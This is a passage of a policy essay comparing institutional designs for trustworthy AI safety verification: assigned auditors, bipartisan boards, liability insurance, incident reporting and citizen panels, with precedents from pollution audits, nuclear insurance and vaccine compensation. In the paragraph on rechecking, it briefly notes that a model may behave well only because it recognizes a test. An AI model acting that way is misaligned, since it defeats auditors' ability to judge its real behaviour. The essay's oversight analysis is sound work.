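A central fund alone would do little for AI evaluators such as METR, which depend on developers more for access than for fees. An assigned auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to please the developer. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, health and transport, and found that all of them gave auditors some way to see confidential information. In AI, developers decide who gets access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models can lose their access or face legal threats.

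Gujarat had around 40 audit firms to assign. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist organizations had only a few hundred people assessing the safety of the most advanced AI. Many of these organizations concentrate on one kind of risk, such as deception or biological weapons, so a lottery among all of them could pick one with the wrong skills. A lottery within each specialty might have only one or two entrants. Small numbers also make it harder to punish bad work, because a regulator with four auditors instead of 40 may tolerate bad work rather than drop one.

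Rechecking raises similar problems. The colleges that repeated Gujarat's readings were not eligible to audit the same plants, so they did not compete with the auditors for business. But AI evaluators are a small community whose members know one another. A government institute such as AISI, which has more than 100 technical staff, could recheck their work, though that would reassure only people who trust the government.

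In one respect, an AI model is easier to recheck than a plant's emissions. Emissions vary from day to day, but a second evaluator can run the same test on an exact copy of the model. This would expose an auditor who had invented or softened a result, but not a model that behaves well because it recognizes the test, since it would probably do so both times. Honest audits also need consequences. Gujarat's plants cut pollution where they were likely to face severe penalties, whereas a developer can legally ignore AISI's findings.

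*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for AI similar to Gujarat's. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and a separate administrator would assign auditors according to their skills. A company could object to an auditor with a conflict of interest but could not pick its own. The proposal is partly a response to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go elsewhere if they disliked the rating. Kalkar and colleagues work for organizations that evaluate AI and could gain from a guaranteed market.

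Arrangements that require less trust would not pay auditors more for a favorable verdict or for finding more failures. In Gujarat, pollution auditors earned a bonus based on how well their results agreed with an independent recheck. A similar scheme for AI could pay auditors more when a second team gets the same results, at least for tests that have a clear answer.

### Rivals who check together

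If a Democrat and a Republican both approve an election count, each party has had someone who could have objected. Many American states use election boards with members from both parties for this reason. Michigan's state board has two members from each party. On November 23, 2020, it certified Joe Biden's victory by three votes to none, with one Republican abstaining. The other Republican, Aaron Van Langevelde, voted to certify despite pressure from within his party.

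That vote was believable because it hurt the member who cast it. Michigan's Republicans did not nominate Van Langevelde for another term, which also gave future members a reason to be more loyal to the party. Six days earlier, the board for the county that includes Detroit had split two to two along party lines. It reversed itself the same evening, and its two Republicans then tried to withdraw their votes. In 2022 Michigan's voters amended the state constitution to make certification a duty, which prevents deadlock mostly by taking away the boards' discretion.

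Mixed boards did not persuade most Republicans nationally, who continued to doubt that Biden had won. Many people never learn who sat on a board, and those who do can dismiss as a traitor a member who votes against their side.

An AI safety board with equal numbers from each side would need a rule for ties. If a tie blocked a release, either side could stop any model, but if a tie allowed it, the board could stop a model only with support from both sides. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces American campaign finance law, has this second problem. It needs four votes to act, but no party can hold more than three of its six seats, so it often does nothing. Commercial arbitration commonly avoids ties by having each side name one member and those two choose a third, so both sides have a say in who casts the deciding vote.

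Opponents can also pay for a check without taking part in it. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. According to Kalkar and colleagues, separate committees oversee its research and review the results, independently of the sponsors and of each other. In the 1990s industry groups disputed two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to premature death. The scientists would not publish the data because they had promised participants confidentiality, but they gave it to a team the institute chose. In 2000 that team confirmed the main findings.

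This is an encouraging precedent for AI, where companies also have evidence they do not want to publish. But the political argument continued, and in 2018 the EPA under the Trump administration proposed limiting its own use of studies whose data were not public. It adopted a version of the rule in January 2021, and a court threw it out within weeks.

Rival experts may not agree about AI even after long discussion. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the skeptical group at 0.12%, and neither moved much toward the other. They looked for nearer-term questions whose answers would bring their estimates closer, but one of the best would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. A mixed panel would be more likely to agree on whether a company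 ran its tests as described than on how much danger remains.

### Liability, insurance and compensation

A company that wrongly calls its product safe may lose little if its victims cannot make it pay. Liability law can require the company to compensate them, and compulsory insurance helps ensure that the money is available. An insurer also has a financial reason to check the product, whichever party is in office.

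Nuclear power is the main precedent. Under the Price–Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 and has amended several times, American reactor operators pay for accidents whether or not they were at fault. They must buy private insurance, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute to a shared pool that brings the total to about $16 billion. Their liability ends there, and Congress would decide what to do about the rest.

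Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that this system turned insurers into useful inspectors. Their engineers regularly visit plants and recommend improvements. One insurer, which the utilities own jointly, requires its members to join an industry safety body. That body once forced out a utility's top executives by telling the utility's board and the federal regulator about warnings the executives had ignored. But federal regulators also inspected the plants, so it is hard to tell how much safer the insurers made them.

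Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for part of the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, or even encouraged them to hide information. Trout thinks insurance could still make AI safer if the law required it specifically for catastrophic risks. Ideally, a specialized insurer owned by the developers would provide it, and no developer could insure itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though the company did not fund the article.

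Insurance is weakest against the largest harms. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima nuclear disaster would cost about $190 billion, roughly 12 times the American limit on nuclear liability. If an AI system had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm would be $100 million a year. An insurer whose payout was capped at $16 billion would expect to lose only $1.6 million a year, so its premium would reflect less than 2% of the expected harm. If a catastrophe killed most people, there might be no insurers or claimants left.

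Trout would leave uninsurable risks to the government, but the public then couldn't rely on a private insurer's judgment for those risks. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) points out that insurers and developers could also disagree about what counts as an AI incident.

A limit on liability can also make an assurance less believable. Opponents of nuclear power have long asked why the industry needs protection from lawsuits if its reactors are so safe.

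Critics of vaccines make the same argument about the federal fund that compensates Americans injured by routine vaccines. Since 1988 people have been able to claim from it without proving that anyone was at fault. A tax on each dose pays for the fund, and in return the law makes it hard to sue the manufacturers. The program helped keep vaccines available when lawsuits were driving companies out of the market, but Kennedy and other critics see it as proof that manufacturers escape responsibility. More than half of the awards are settlements in which the government did not conclude that a vaccine caused the injury, but the total paid out, more than $5 billion, can look like an admission of widespread harm.

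COVID vaccines came under a separate compensation program, which by mid-2025 had received more than 13,000 claims over COVID vaccines and treatments and had paid a few dozen. Many of the rejected claims may have been weak, but a distrustful person could reasonably conclude that a promise of compensation meant little. If AI companies offered compensation as a sign of confidence, people would need to see them pay valid claims.

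### Open evidence and incident reports

Published evidence lets skeptics rely on an expert they choose. This seems to help with elections, where an experiment by Jaffe and colleagues found that posting an audit's results raised confidence more than anything else tested. But AI companies often have better reasons for secrecy than election officials do.

One compromise is to let an outsider read the complete document and say whether the redactions are reasonable. Brundage and colleagues note that METR has tried this. The public still has to trust METR, but on a narrower question than whether the model is safe.

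Companies can also misuse open methods. Raji and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised its product as "100% accurate" based on a method from the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the legal and ethical objections to how Clearview had collected people's photographs.

Incident reports show how a system fails in real use, if people are willing to file them. American aviation has had a confidential reporting system since 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The system has collected more than two million reports. There is no comparison group to show how many of those who filed them would have told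 the FAA directly, but the reasoning behind the design is sound.

AI companies also have reasons to hesitate before reporting problems. State laws now require the largest developers to report serious incidents to governments that can also fine them. Brundage and colleagues warn that hostile news coverage could lead developers to hide problems and assessors to soften their conclusions. A separate body could collect confidential reports of less serious incidents and near misses, then publish the patterns. The public would see less detail, but companies would probably report more fully.

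Raw reports can also mislead the public. Anyone can submit or read reports in VAERS, the American database of health problems that occur after vaccination. The reports include problems that the vaccine did not cause. In 2016 the psychologist Laura Scherer and colleagues published an experiment in which Americans read about the vaccine against HPV. People who also saw detailed VAERS reports were less willing to accept the vaccine and less inclined to trust the CDC's judgment that it was safe. Yet most of them thought the vaccine had caused few or none of the reported problems.

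AI incident reports could similarly lower acceptance, because a vivid story about a chatbot gives readers little idea of how often such incidents happen. Publishing the number of users and the result of each investigation would help, though investigators may not always find the cause. Lower acceptance is the right response if the reports reveal a real danger.

### Panels of ordinary citizens

A citizen panel brings together randomly chosen members of the public, who have no careers in the industry or government to protect. They hear from experts, discuss an issue and make recommendations. Participants often change their views, but an AI safety panel would need to persuade the millions of people who did not take part.

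In *Catching the 'Deliberative Wave'?*, Goldberg and Bächtiger (2022) tested what people who don't serve on citizen panels want from them. In December 2020 they showed 2,039 people in Germany a short video and arguments about the panels, then had them choose between pairs of hypothetical ones. People preferred panels that were large, randomly chosen and clearly in agreement. They were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to choose a panel that made binding decisions than one that gave advice.

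The panel's verdict mattered more. People were about 6.5 points more likely to choose a panel that agreed with them. The effect was equally strong among people who distrusted the political system and people who were content with it, so distrustful people were not simply looking for a fair process run by people like themselves.

Distrustful Germans differed in how they felt about panels. On a scale from 1 to 7, people dissatisfied with democracy rated the panels lower on average than satisfied people did (4.16 versus 4.36), while people with populist views rated them higher than everyone else did (4.38 versus 4.12). Both groups minded binding decisions less than other people did and were more open to panels without politicians, but they were mostly indifferent to these features rather than in favor of them.

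Pow's *Mini-Publics and the Wider Public* reports a survey experiment in Northern Ireland, where political divisions are deep. Changing how a panel's members were selected had no overall effect on its perceived legitimacy, though individuals reacted differently. Choosing members by lottery may therefore matter little to the public, even if it looks fair to organizers.

*Scaling Up?* (Germann and colleagues, 2022), an experiment with 1,309 people in Ireland, found that panels made decisions seem more legitimate, but mainly when the authorities followed their recommendations. It made no difference whether elected politicians or voters in a referendum overruled the panel. An AI regulator that promises to follow a panel's advice is therefore letting non-experts make a technical decision, but if it overrules the panel, it may gain little from having consulted it.

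The panel also has to look like the population. Germann's *Mini-publics, lack of representativeness and legitimacy beliefs* reports another experiment, with 1,308 people, in which even minor biases in a panel's membership substantially reduced the gain in legitimacy, and larger ones could eliminate it. Recruiting a representative panel is difficult because most people decline to take part. Only 3% of those invited to Belgium's G1000 panel in 2011 agreed to attend. Organizers can balance the final group by age, sex and education, but people who distrust institutions may be especially likely to refuse, and official records do not show who distrusts institutions.

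Several citizen panels have given advice on how AI should behave or how governments should handle it. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University organized online discussions about chatbots among 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A British panel of 11 people met that November, around the time of the government's AI safety summit, and 60 Belgians met over three weekends in 2024. None of these panels decided whether a particular model was safe, so they provide little evidence about whether outsiders would accept such a decision.

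A panel would also need experts to explain the tests, and whoever chose those experts could influence the result. Letting rival sides each name some of the experts would make such influence harder. The panel could then focus on questions that do not need technical training, such as how much risk is tolerable for a given benefit and who should bear that risk.

### Which designs have the best evidence

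The table ranks the designs separately on the two outcomes, with 1 for the strongest evidence. A design can rank high even if its effect is small or unfavorable.

| Design | Making checkers more truthful | Making the public more accepting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigned auditors, central pay and rechecks | 1. A randomized trial with a large effect | 3. Indirect, from people's preference for outside audits over self-audits |
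| Open evidence and incident reports | 2. Long use in aviation and a successful reanalysis of secret data | 2. Experiments that point in different directions |
| Liability and insurance | 3. Inspections of nuclear plants, alongside federal ones | 5. Histories in which critics used liability limits and payouts as arguments |
| Rivals who check together | 4. A few cases, some of which ended in deadlock | 4. The same cases, with little sign that doubters changed their minds |
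| Citizen panels | Not applicable, because panels depend on other people's checks | 1. Several experiments, with gains that depend on the verdict and on what the government does with it |

Assigning auditors did more to make reporting honest than the other designs, but there is hardly any direct evidence on whether the public accepts the results. For citizen panels, the evidence on public acceptance is stronger than the evidence on honest reporting. Assigned auditors are the safer place to start because their reports would be more trustworthy even if few people noticed the change.

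The proposed experiment with a contested auditor could show whether people notice such arrangements. Researchers would need to add a comparison between an auditor chosen by the company and one chosen by lottery whose tests a second team had repeated.
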